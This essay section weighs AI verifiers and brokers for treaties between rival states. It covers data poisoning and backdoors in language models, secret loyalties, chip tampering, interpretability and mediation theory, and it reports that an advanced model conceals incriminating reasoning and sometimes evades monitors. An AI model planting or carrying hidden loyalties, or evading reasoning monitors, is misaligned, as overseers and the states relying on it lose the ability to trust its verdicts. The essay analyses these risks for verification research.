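Diverse double-compiling shows only that a compiler matches its source code. If the source code contains a backdoor, an honest rebuild will reproduce it. For a language model, the equivalent of source code includes the training data, which is far too large for anyone to read in full.

A cheat would need to add only a little poisoned text to a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, putting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

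The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

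Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and no model in the study learned to misjudge evidence in one state's favour. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German or obey harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a state might have to plant its documents late in training or plant more of them. The pattern might not hold for today's largest models, which have many times 13 billion weights.

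The training set of the largest models was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to read about 1.9 million.

An AI monitor could read all of a model's training data. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 samples of 100 conversations from their diluted training sets and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did. They regard this kind of monitoring as the best first line of defence against a secret loyalty, and it clearly outperformed questioning the finished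 model.

But even 3 per cent is roughly 20,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models. In that last sample, the monitor gave its highest rating to two of about 97 harmless conversations. The sample is tiny, but a monitor with the same error rate would produce about 3 million false alarms among 155 million harmless documents. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned training data that any monitor would rate as harmless.

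Two states building a verifier together could reduce the problem. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing samples of the data to their origin and using public datasets too old for anyone to have prepared them for the purpose. An old dataset would make the verifier somewhat less capable. It would also protect only the early stage of training, since the states would still have to write new examples to train the model to carry out inspections. There would be far fewer of these examples, so the states could check them much more thoroughly.

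### The chips and the code

A sound model can give false answers on a rigged machine. A chip might alter certain results, or its firmware (the basic software built into it) might load different weights. The machine might also send the host's secrets to the rival.

Baker and colleagues divide the machine into layers, from the verifier's own program down to the chip. For each layer, the states need to see the design, confirm that the machine matches it and search the design for flaws. Simpler software makes this easier. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. A verifier's machine has a narrow job, so it could rely on software with tens of thousands of lines.

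Thompson's problem also arises with firmware. When a machine starts up, its firmware normally reports which version is running, so a rigged version could falsely report that it is unmodified. Inspectors may therefore have to open the chip and scan the memory that holds the first part of the firmware.

The same approach can check the chip's circuits. Inspectors pick chips at random, strip them down one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the agreed design. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, so inspectors could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and working on all the copies at once.

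Harack is much more doubtful that this would work on advanced AI chips. No known method can image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, and none can prove that the chips left in use are identical to the ones destroyed. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because the semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to investigate faults and patent disputes.

Their disagreement matters most if one rigged chip is enough to open the whole system to an attacker. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors destroy 100. If the attacker had to rig 500 chips, the inspectors would almost certainly find one. If the attacker needed only one, they would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

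Building the chips together would avoid this, but the leading manufacturers and their governments guard their methods. Harack therefore prefers to leave the fast chips unverified and surround them with simpler devices that both states can examine, since inspectors can reliably image older, single-layer chips. These devices could record everything that enters and leaves a sealed group of AI chips.

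If the states cannot agree on one such device, each could attach its own to the same cable. Both devices would fingerprint the same traffic, and any mismatch would alert both sides. As in Wheeler's test, a rigged device would have to match one that its builder does not control to go undetected. The states could check the verifier in the same way, by running the same model on two machines, one from each side, and comparing the answers. That would expose a machine that changed a verdict, but not one that gave the right verdict while leaking the host's files.

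The host would rely on the enclosure to stop leaks. It could have tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and sensors for sound and movement. Devices inside could answer an encrypted signal every few seconds to show that nobody had replaced them. But the sensors can also leak information. Measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal the data it is processing, so inspectors might have to accept averages. AI chips also break down often. Each repair gives someone a chance to tamper with the machine, so an inspector would have to attend.

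Both states also need to know that the model in the enclosure is the one they inspected. Scher and Thiergart propose checking this with secure hardware that confirms the code and weights are the same in testing and in use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of their work cautions that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key that such checks depend on. Harack writes that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could survive a serious attack by a capable state. The parts of a secure machine mostly exist, but no one has shown that they would withstand the adversaries a shared verifier would face.

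### What a careful cheat could still do

A search of the finished model that finds nothing is good evidence against a fixed trigger but little evidence against a flexible loyalty, which is harder to plant. In the experiments by Lamerton and Roger, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to work 70 per cent of the time. A state could perhaps hide a few hundred documents from a rival with equal access to the data, but tens of thousands of suspicious conversations would be much harder to hide. A cheating state would therefore have to choose between a backdoor that is easier to find in the model and one that is easier to find in the data. A state with better methods might need far fewer examples.

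Repeating the training can show that the agreed data and code produced the weights, and checking the machine can show that it is running those weights. Neither check can show that the data are harmless or that the model has no backdoor. If one state has hidden a backdoor in the agreed data, the model will still pass both checks, and someone will have to find the backdoor by examining the data or the model itself.

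A member of staff might reveal a backdoor that technical checks miss. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade these checks until research has advanced considerably, and they recommend interviews and whistleblower protection as separate sources of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, although a backdoor might need only two or three people to know about it. In a joint project, those people would have to hide their work from colleagues employed by the rival state, some of whom would be there to look for backdoors.

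## The conflict between capability and inspectability

Rival states might want a language model as a verifier because it can draw conclusions that nobody wrote rules for, but the same ability makes it hard to inspect. The general claim is that the more a verifier can infer from evidence, the harder it is to show in advance how it will respond to evidence its users have not tested it on. If this always holds, states must choose between a verifier they can inspect and one that can answer the questions they care about most.

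### A warhead checker with 4,237 transistors

In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors in the United States saw a radiation detector's light turn green to confirm that a weapon component was real. Princeton's Alexander Glaser recalls in the university's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) that one inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

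Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe a device meant to answer that complaint. It is an information barrier, like the AVNG, but it runs on an Apple IIe home computer. The computer's 6502 processor is a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. The device compares an item with a template, in this case a stored measurement of a genuine warhead:

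1. A detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two or three minutes in a typical inspection.
2. The computer sorts them by energy into 12 bands.
3. For each band, it takes the difference between the item's count and the template's count, squares it and divides by the template's count.
4. It adds up the 12 results. The item passes if the total is below a limit that the two sides have negotiated.

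If a band should contain 10,000 counts but contains 10,100, it adds 1 to the total, about what chance alone would add. If it contains 10,800, it adds 64. Two such bands would take the total past 100, the limit that Kütt and Glaser used in their tests. They tested the device on radioactive sources rather than a warhead, measuring a cobalt source 150 times and then 150 more times with a weak caesium source beside it. The device clearly separated the two sets of measurements.

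The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly as many characters as two pages of a book. Other people have photographed the 6502's circuits and rebuilt the chip from individual transistors, so outsiders understand its design unusually well. The chip's age also helps, because a factory in the 1970s had no reason to rig it for a warhead inspection that nobody had planned yet.

These arguments apply to the original chip, but manufacturers still make the 6502, so a host could pass off a rigged modern copy as an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways of detecting this, such as X-ray microscopy and tests of a chip's age. Like the neutron-beam comparison, their device cannot show that the template is genuine.

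### A modern chip and a modern model

NVIDIA says its Rubin AI chip has 336 billion transistors, about 79 million times as many as the 6502 processor. An inspector who checked one transistor a second would need 71 minutes for the 6502 and more than 10,000 years for Rubin.

Companies rarely publish the size of their most capable models, but some openly available models are very large. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token because it divides much of its network into 896 groups and sends each token through 16. A group that mattered only for rare inputs could therefore play little part in most tests.

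Language models are hard to inspect partly because of their size, but also because nobody chose a purpose for any single weight. By contrast, engineers gave each transistor in the 6502 processor a purpose that another engineer can work out. A database with a trillion entries would also be much easier to check than a model with a trillion weights, because a short program could apply the same test to every entry.

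### A better analyst also finds more secrets

Capability creates a second problem, this one for the host. An AI that can detect a banned training run can also learn other things from the data the host supplies to show compliance. Daley points out that a record of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can learn still more by combining this data with satellite images, scientific publications and information about hiring.

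Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He fears that it would set off a feedback loop:

1. The host worries about what its rival could infer, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the host is complying.
3. Officials and politicians whose approval the agreement needs use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
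4. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more worried.

Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. That depends on how much it improves detection compared with how much it improves spying. Suppose an inspector must see a third of the host's records to deter cheating, and the host would refuse to open more than half. Suppose a better AI then halves the access the inspector needs, to a sixth. If it also extracts twice as many secrets from each record, the host's limit falls to a quarter, and the two can still agree on a share between a sixth and a quarter. If it extracts four times as many, the limit falls to an eighth and no deal is possible. Daley has no measurements of either effect, so the loop is only a plausible danger.

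Daley's remedy is filterability, which would separate the evidence of compliance from the host's secrets and let the host audit the monitoring. Experts would test how much information leaks when an inspector asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley expects this to slow the loop but not stop it, because no such safeguard can limit what a rival's intelligence services learn elsewhere.

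*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes one attempt at this kind of separation. An AI auditor in secure hardware reads private files and answers only true-or-false questions, and a cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session. But specifying the location of a missile site takes only about 43 bits, so the host would also need to control which questions the inspector could ask.

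Simplifying a verifier can make it easier to inspect but does not protect the host's secrets, because once data leave the site, the rival can analyse them with the best AI it has. The states can protect those secrets only by limiting what the verifier releases.

### Making capable models easier to read

Some researchers dispute that capability and inspectability conflict so sharply. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation added later is a separate, simpler account of the model, so it may be wrong in the unusual cases that a cheat would exploit. Rudin also rejects the assumption that an understandable model must be less accurate.

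Simple rules can most plausibly match a large neural network when the inputs are already meaningful numbers. For example, a few rules about chips, hours and temperature might do as well at judging whether a data centre's power use fits its declared work. But nobody has written a small set of rules that can interpret text such as a ministry's emails.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make language models themselves easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of such a network connects to only a few others, which makes it easier to trace how the model performs a task. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform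 it. The parts they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to decide whether a list in a program needed one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treated a high average as a sign of a nested list. They realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close it with too few brackets. When they tried long lists, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An inspector would want to find a verifier's weaknesses this way, by understanding how it works rather than by stumbling on them in tests.

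Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. Making a model sparser made it easier to read but less capable, though both readability and capability improved when the model was made larger with the same number of nonzero weights. Two states that needed only one verifier could afford the extra computation, but the researchers have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

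Even the sparse models remain mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time and had a language model describe the kind of text on which that weight mattered. They then tested each description on new text. In two sparse models, about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights had a description that passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. This method would probably miss a backdoor, because a weight that mattered only when a trigger appeared would seem to do nothing on ordinary text.

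Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Among leading commercial models, this evidence has recently become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

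OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a large simulation. A model can therefore become safer while the evidence for its safety becomes weaker. The company that trained the model may have other reasons to trust it, but a rival state would have to rely mainly on what it could check.

A comparison of two models from one company cannot show that greater capability caused the decline, because the design may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal signals through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing words. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the method until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Companies adopt such designs for efficiency, but two states commissioning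 a verifier could choose a slower design that does more of its reasoning in words. Even then, the written reasoning may not show what determined the model's answer.

### Powerful search, simple checking

States may not need to understand a capable system if they can check its results. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, even if it came from a rival or a rigged machine.

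Proof checkers apply this idea to mathematics. A person or an AI finds a proof, which may run to thousands of steps, and writes it in a formal language. A much simpler program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If the checker works properly, a flaw in the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

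*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers how to check an AI's claims about private data. The checker must confirm a claim with far less work than the original computation, ideally without learning anything else. Some claims also depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test.

An AI verifying a treaty might search ten million chip records and find two that place the same chip in different cities at the same time. A short program that experts from both states had read could confirm that the two records had valid signatures, the same serial number and overlapping dates, so neither state would have to trust the AI that found them. But the program could not show that the AI had reported everything it found.

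*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that hold secrets. An inspector needs only one prompt that causes a leak to show that a system leaks, but must rule out every prompt in the agreed range to show that it doesn't. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so nobody could try them all.

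A finding of "not compliant" is usually the first kind of claim, and a finding of "compliant" is usually the second. Simple checking therefore protects a host from false accusations much better than it protects an inspecting state from false clearances. False clearances are the main danger if the host has put a backdoor in the verifier.

The inspecting state could reduce this danger by supplying the search system. The system would run on a sealed machine on the host's premises, and a finding could leave only after passing the agreed check. The inspecting state would have no reason to make its own system miss violations, and a false accusation would fail the check. The two states would not need a shared AI and would have to agree only on the checker and the sealed machine.

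The host would still have to watch for hidden messages, as with Simmons's missile sensors. If the host's records contained 1,000 genuine but trivial discrepancies, the AI could convey ten bits by choosing which one to report. The states could release only the fact that the checker had confirmed a violation, which would reduce the message to one bit. But the inspecting state would then have no evidence to show its allies.

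### Which treaty questions are cheap to check

Some claims that something did not happen can be checked by accounting for everything a fixed set of equipment did. For example, 10,000 chips have 7.44 million chip-hours in March. An AI could match each chip-hour to a declared job, and a short program could confirm that none was missing or counted twice and that the total was within the limit.

Inspectors would also need evidence that the account was true. They could repeat some of the declared work on their own hardware to measure the energy it needs, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) suggests, and compare the result with the site's power use. Any unexplained energy might have gone into hidden work. They could not repeat undeclared work, so they would have to make assumptions about its efficiency.

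All this covers only the declared chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that a verification scheme is only as strong as its weakest part.

| Treaty question | What a simple check can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared chips stay within the agreed total? | The signed records cover every hour and add up to less than the limit | Whether the records match what the chips did |
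| Did a declared training run use the agreed data and code? | Repeating parts of the run gives matching results | Small changes in the parts that nobody repeated |
| Did anyone run a banned program on the declared chips? | A signed record of one such run, if the AI finds it | Whether there were other runs |
| Is there an undeclared data centre? | A visit can confirm a site that the AI has found | Whether there are sites it has not found |
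| Is a laboratory preparing to build a banned weapon? | The documents that the AI cites are genuine | What they mean, and whether others contradict them |

An AI could still save a lot of work on the last question. It might select 12 documents from an archive of four million, and a program could confirm that they matched fingerprints the host had supplied earlier. But someone would have to read the documents and decide what they meant, and an inspector who read them would learn any other secrets they contained. A hostile AI could also select 12 passages that made an innocent project look guilty. The host could use its own AI to find documents that supported its account, but it would then have to reveal even more of its archive.

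## Why adversaries accepted mediators, including biased ones

A verifier examines records of what a state has done, but a broker needs to know what each state would accept and how well it would fare if the talks failed. A weak state has good reason to hide this from its rival, and a strong one can't easily prove that it isn't bluffing. Rivals often turn to outsiders for help. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites figures showing that mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those from 1990 onwards. It also shows how a mediator with no money, army or information of its own can make war less likely.

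### What a weak state will tell only a mediator

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. War destroys 30 per cent of the territory's value. Two equally matched states would each expect 0.35 from a war, while a strong state fighting a weak one would take all of the remaining 0.7.

An equal split suits two weak states, but a strong state that knew its rival was weak would rather fight. If it could get more simply by claiming to be strong, weak states would make the same claim. The only way to deter them is to make the claim risky, so talks must sometimes fail when both states say they are strong. The equations of Hörner and colleagues give these results for the best possible version of each procedure:

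| Procedure | Strong state's share against a weak one | Chance that talks between two strong states fail | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 0.7 | 80% | 20% |
| Mediator | 0.7 or 0.5, averaging 0.625 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Arbitrator who can enforce a decision | 0.625 | 50% | 12.5% |

The mediator does better than direct talks because it hears each state in private and does not pass on everything it learns. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes an equal split 37.5 per cent of the time. When both states are strong, it proposes an equal split half the time and walks out the other half. A strong state that receives this proposal therefore cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. There is a 43 per cent chance that the rival is weak, so fighting would bring an expected payoff of 0.43 × 0.7 + 0.57 × 0.35, or 0.5. That is no better than the proposal,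 so the strong state has no reason to reject it.

An arbitrator could impose 0.625 on a strong state directly. The mediator can't impose terms, but its proposals average the same amount, so it is just as effective.

This result holds only if the mediator keeps confidences, favours neither side and has no private information of its own. It must also be able to walk out on two strong states, even though both would prefer an equal split to war. If weak states expected it to relent, they would all claim to be strong. The mediator's advantage also depends on how likely a state is to be strong. With these figures, direct talks do just as well if that chance is below 40 per cent, and an equal split always prevents war if it is above 57 per cent.

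Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the states are hiding. Fey and Ramsay find that a mediator with no information of its own adds nothing to direct talks. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to the kind of secret. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each state hides how much a war would cost it, which doesn't affect how well its rival would do in one. If a state hides its strength instead, its rival lacks information it needs to decide whether to fight.

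*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory on people, with a computer as the mediator. The subjects knew its exact rules. They admitted weakness more often to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but they reached peace no more often with its mediation than without it.

One reason is that the best form of mediation can fail when even a few parties lie. In the example above, a strong state offered an equal split is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak state in ten falsely claims to be strong, fighting becomes slightly better for the strong state. If every strong state then fought, nearly half of all disputes would end in war. Subjects in the experiment rejected fewer proposals than the theory predicts when some people lie, but still enough to cancel the benefit of mediation.

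### A mediator who only wants peace

Some mediators bring their own information, perhaps from their intelligence services, and the states in the dispute have to decide whether to believe it. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a state will believe a mediator's warning that its rival will fight only if the mediator is biased towards the state it is warning.

In Kydd's model, state A holds part of a disputed territory and can offer some of it to B to avoid a war. In his example, A holds 60 per cent of the territory and has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost A 0.3 of the territory's value and B somewhere between 0 and 0.4, so there is an even chance that B would rather fight than accept the status quo. The mediator's estimate of B's resolve is right 60 per cent of the time.

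Suppose the mediator believes B probably won't fight. If it says so, A will keep 50 per cent of the territory, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. If it lies and says B is willing to fight, A will keep only about 42 per cent, and the chance of war falls to about 3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say B is willing to fight. A knows this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

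A mediator that also wants A to do well has a reason not to frighten A into needless concessions. If war would harm the mediator as much as it would harm A, the mediator will be honest only if it values A's share at least 78 per cent as much as A does. If it values A's share more than 138 per cent as much as A does, it will lie to encourage A to hold out.

In Kydd's figures, mediation of this kind does not make conflict less likely, although he concludes that it does. With an honest mediator, the chance of war is 20 per cent after one message and 5 per cent after the other. Both messages are equally likely, so the average is 12.5 per cent, the same as without a mediator. The benefit in this case is that A makes larger concessions when B is more likely to fight.

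Kydd compares two real warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. His envoy correctly told Argentina's president that Britain would fight, but the president did not believe it. Haig later wrote that his sympathy was with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Serbia, when Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd credits Russia's known sympathy for Serbia.

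These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Serbia had already endured more than two months of bombing. Kydd also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

### Vouching for both sides

Two states that both want an agreement may still fail to reach one because each expects the other to cheat. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, considers a mediator who knows something about each state's past behavior and privately tells each whether the other can be trusted. Bias makes a mediator less credible in this role.

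In a simple example, two states are deciding whether to disarm, and each will do so only if the mediator vouches for the other. The mediator gains 1 if both disarm, gains nothing if neither does, and loses 2 if one disarms and the other cheats. Vouching for a state that is 90 per cent likely to keep its word is worth 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Vouching for one that is only 40 per cent likely to is worth 0.4 − 1.2, or −0.8, so the mediator will warn the other state instead.

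A mediator who wanted only cooperation would lose nothing when a state cheated, so it would vouch even for a state that might cheat, and its assurances would be worthless. A mediator biased towards that state would have even more reason to vouch for it. The mediator could still be honest with the state it favoured about the rival, but the rival could not rely on what the mediator said about the favoured state.

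Kydd's two results differ mainly because the mediator has a different job in each. In the earlier model, it has to convince one state, so it can take that state's side, while in the later model it has to convince both in order to build trust. The earlier model also left out mediators who prefer a compromise to either side's ideal outcome. These mediators are the best at building trust, and they would rather see no agreement than either state cheated. But in both models, nobody believes a mediator who cares only about avoiding war.

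Reputation can make up for a moderate bias. If states stop hiring mediators who have vouched for a state that cheated, a mediator who wants future work has a reason to be honest. That reason is weaker when a single success would be worth more than any later work. Kydd's example is Bill Clinton at the 2000 Camp David talks, where a settlement between Israel and the Palestinians would have been an enormous achievement and he had little reason to expect another chance like it.

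### The record of biased mediators

Statistical studies have often found that biased mediators do at least as well as neutral ones. The political scientist Burcu Savun reported in 2008 that mediators in international disputes were more likely to succeed if they were biased, and if they knew more about the disputants. According to *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, she distinguished absolute bias, a leaning towards one side considered alone, from relative bias, which also takes account of the mediator's relationship with the other side.

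In a 2009 study of civil wars, the peace researcher Isak Svensson found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with detailed provisions, such as power-sharing. He argued that neutral mediators hurry to end the war, while biased ones make sure the agreement protects the side they favor.

Mediators with ties to both sides may be better still. *Leanings and Dealings* looks at international organisations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004. Organisations with some member states backing each side did better than those whose members took no interest.

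None of these studies could assign mediators at random. Warring parties choose whom to accept, and neutral mediators may get the disputes that nobody else wants. Biased mediators are also often powerful states that can offer money or threaten to withdraw support. Kydd supports his argument with a study which found that states challenging the status quo did worse in a crisis when the mediator was their ally, but he acknowledges that the ally may have either persuaded or forced them to concede. An AI broker would have no aid to offer or troops to send, so these results are weak evidence that a biased one would succeed.

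### Algeria and the American hostages

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The two governments broke off relations, and Iran refused to negotiate directly. A year after the seizure, Algerian diplomats began carrying proposals between the two governments. Algeria had closer political ties to Iran than to the United States, and its embassy in Washington was already representing Iranian interests there. The United States still accepted Algeria as a mediator because Iran would listen to it.

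The United States and Iran reached their agreement of January 1981 without signing a joint text. Algeria issued declarations setting out what each had promised, and each government gave Algeria its formal consent. The United States moved almost $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could be released only when Algeria certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran. Neither side had to trust the other to act first, and Algeria's part in the exchange was to confirm a departure that would soon be public knowledge.

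Algeria kept its word, but Iran's secrets still leaked through rigged Crypto AG cipher machines. An honest AI broker running on a compromised network would have the same problem.

The agreement also created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which rules on disputes such as those over seized property and broken contracts. Each government appoints three of its nine members. Those six choose the other three from third countries, or an outside authority does so if they cannot agree. Most cases go to a panel with one member from each group. Neither government has to treat its rival's appointees as neutral, because the third-country members cast the deciding votes when the two sides' appointees disagree.

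In 1984 two Iranian members of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal physically attacked a Swedish member. Iran eventually replaced them, and the tribunal carried on. One reason it could survive was that successful American claimants did not depend on Iran's goodwill to be paid. Their awards came from an account that started with $1 billion of Iran's money, which Iran had to top up if the balance fell below $500 million.

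Rival states could copy this arrangement with three AI models, one from each side and one chosen jointly. Each side's model could raise arguments the others missed. But whenever the two national models disagreed, the third would decide the case, so the states would still need good reason to trust it.

### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to let five judges from the International Court of Justice decide, under the formal authority of the British Crown. The judges awarded the islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina declared the decision void in January 1978, and the two countries nearly went to war that December.

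In January 1979 Argentina and Chile asked Pope John Paul II to mediate and promised not to use force. His 1980 proposal left the disputed islands with Chile but gave Argentina rights in the surrounding waters. Chile accepted it, but Argentina's military government did not. That government collapsed after its defeat in the Falklands. Its elected successor put a revised agreement to a referendum in 1984, and more than 80 per cent of voters approved it.

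Argentina accepted the loss of islands it had refused to give up when the arbitrators ruled. The Pope had great moral authority in two Catholic countries, and he could propose a trade involving sea as well as land. The change of government also helped, so mediation alone does not explain the settlement. His clearest contribution was to keep the two sides talking for almost six years, during which Argentina could reject a proposal without repudiating a binding decision.

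The Beagle Channel case also shows a limit of the comparison by Hörner and colleagues, who find that a mediator can match an arbitrator with the power to enforce a decision. The judges had no such power, so when Argentina refused to comply, their award had no more practical force than a mediator's proposal.

### What would make an AI broker credible

An AI could be more credible than a human mediator in one respect. Kydd objects that the mediator in theories like Hörner and colleagues' is "really an automaton", because a real mediator who wanted peace would not walk out on a possible deal. An AI broker could be such an automaton. The two states could publish its rules and jointly draw the random number that determines when it walks out. A short program would be enough for a dispute as simple as the one in the example, and experts from both states could check every line.

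But even if the program can bind itself to withdraw, it can't stop the governments from negotiating with each other afterward. Two strong states would both prefer an equal split to war, so they might agree on one without the program. If weak states expected this second chance at a deal, they would again have a reason to lie.

Most disputes are too complicated for a fixed formula, so a language model mediating them would need some aim to guide its judgement. The obvious aim, preventing war, would give it the same motive to lie that makes Kydd's peace-loving mediator impossible to believe. Developers could instead train it to tell the truth even when a lie would prevent a war. The states would then need evidence that the training had worked, and secret loyalties are hard to find in a finished model.

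Reputation would also work differently for an AI, which loses nothing when a client dismisses it, so the penalty for dishonesty would have to fall on the people who built it. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators are more credible because their press is more likely to expose a deception, and they would then lose support at home. Keeping sealed records of everything the broker was told and said, and opening them after an agreed number of years, might have a similar effect. This would deter a company that hoped to sell more brokers, but it would be much less likely to deter a state that had hidden a loyalty in the model for use in one decisive crisis.

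Kydd's earlier model suggests that a state is more likely to believe a warning about its rival's resolve from its own AI adviser, which is openly on its side, than from a shared one. The rival would not want to show that adviser its military plans, but it might let the adviser read them on a sealed machine that could send out only one of two answers, "concede" or "hold firm". A resolved rival would gain from being believed, so it would have some reason to agree, and the other state might take a refusal as a sign of weakness. The rival would still have to trust that the machine could not leak its plans.

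States that trusted neither the model nor the seal could start with a job like Algeria's in January 1981. The broker would hold a payment or document and release it after an agreed event, and both states could check for themselves whether the event had happened.

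## What impartiality between rival states could mean

Two rival states could both demand an impartial AI and mean different things by it. They might want a system that applies the same rule to both, makes mistakes about both equally often, divides gains fairly, or takes orders from neither. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the states have to decide which they want before anyone can build or test the system.

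### Symmetry

Take a case involving states A and B, and write its mirror image, in which every fact about A becomes a fact about B and the reverse. A symmetric system gives the mirrored answer. If *x* is the original case and *x*′ is the mirror image, then

finding on A in *x* = finding on B in *x*′

A symmetric mediator that proposed giving state A 60 per cent of a disputed territory would have to propose giving state B 60 per cent if the two states' positions were swapped.

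Symmetry rules out favouritism based on a state's name, but it allows rules that happen to suit one side. Suppose a verifier treats a secret electricity contract as a sign of hidden work, whichever state signed it. If A publishes its contracts and B has always kept them secret for ordinary commercial reasons, innocent sites in B will attract more suspicion than innocent sites in A. Deleting the states' names from the files would not help. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) notes that a rule can be biased between two groups even if it is given no information about who belongs to which.

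The states must also agree on which facts the verifier may use. If A broke an earlier treaty, a symmetric verifier can start by rating A as more likely to cheat, provided it would rate B the same way with the same record. The two states would probably disagree about whether this is common sense or prejudice against A.

### Equal error rates

A verifier has equal error rates if its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent facilities it accuses, is the same for both states, and so is its miss rate, the share of violations it fails to catch. Suppose it checks 1,000 facilities in each state, catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 4 per cent of innocent facilities. A breaks the rules more often than B:

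| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities in violation | 200 | 50 |
| Violations caught | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 32 | 38 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 85% | 54% |

An alarm about A is usually right, while an alarm about B is right only slightly more than half the time. B could fairly complain that the verifier's accusations against it are less reliable than those against its rival.

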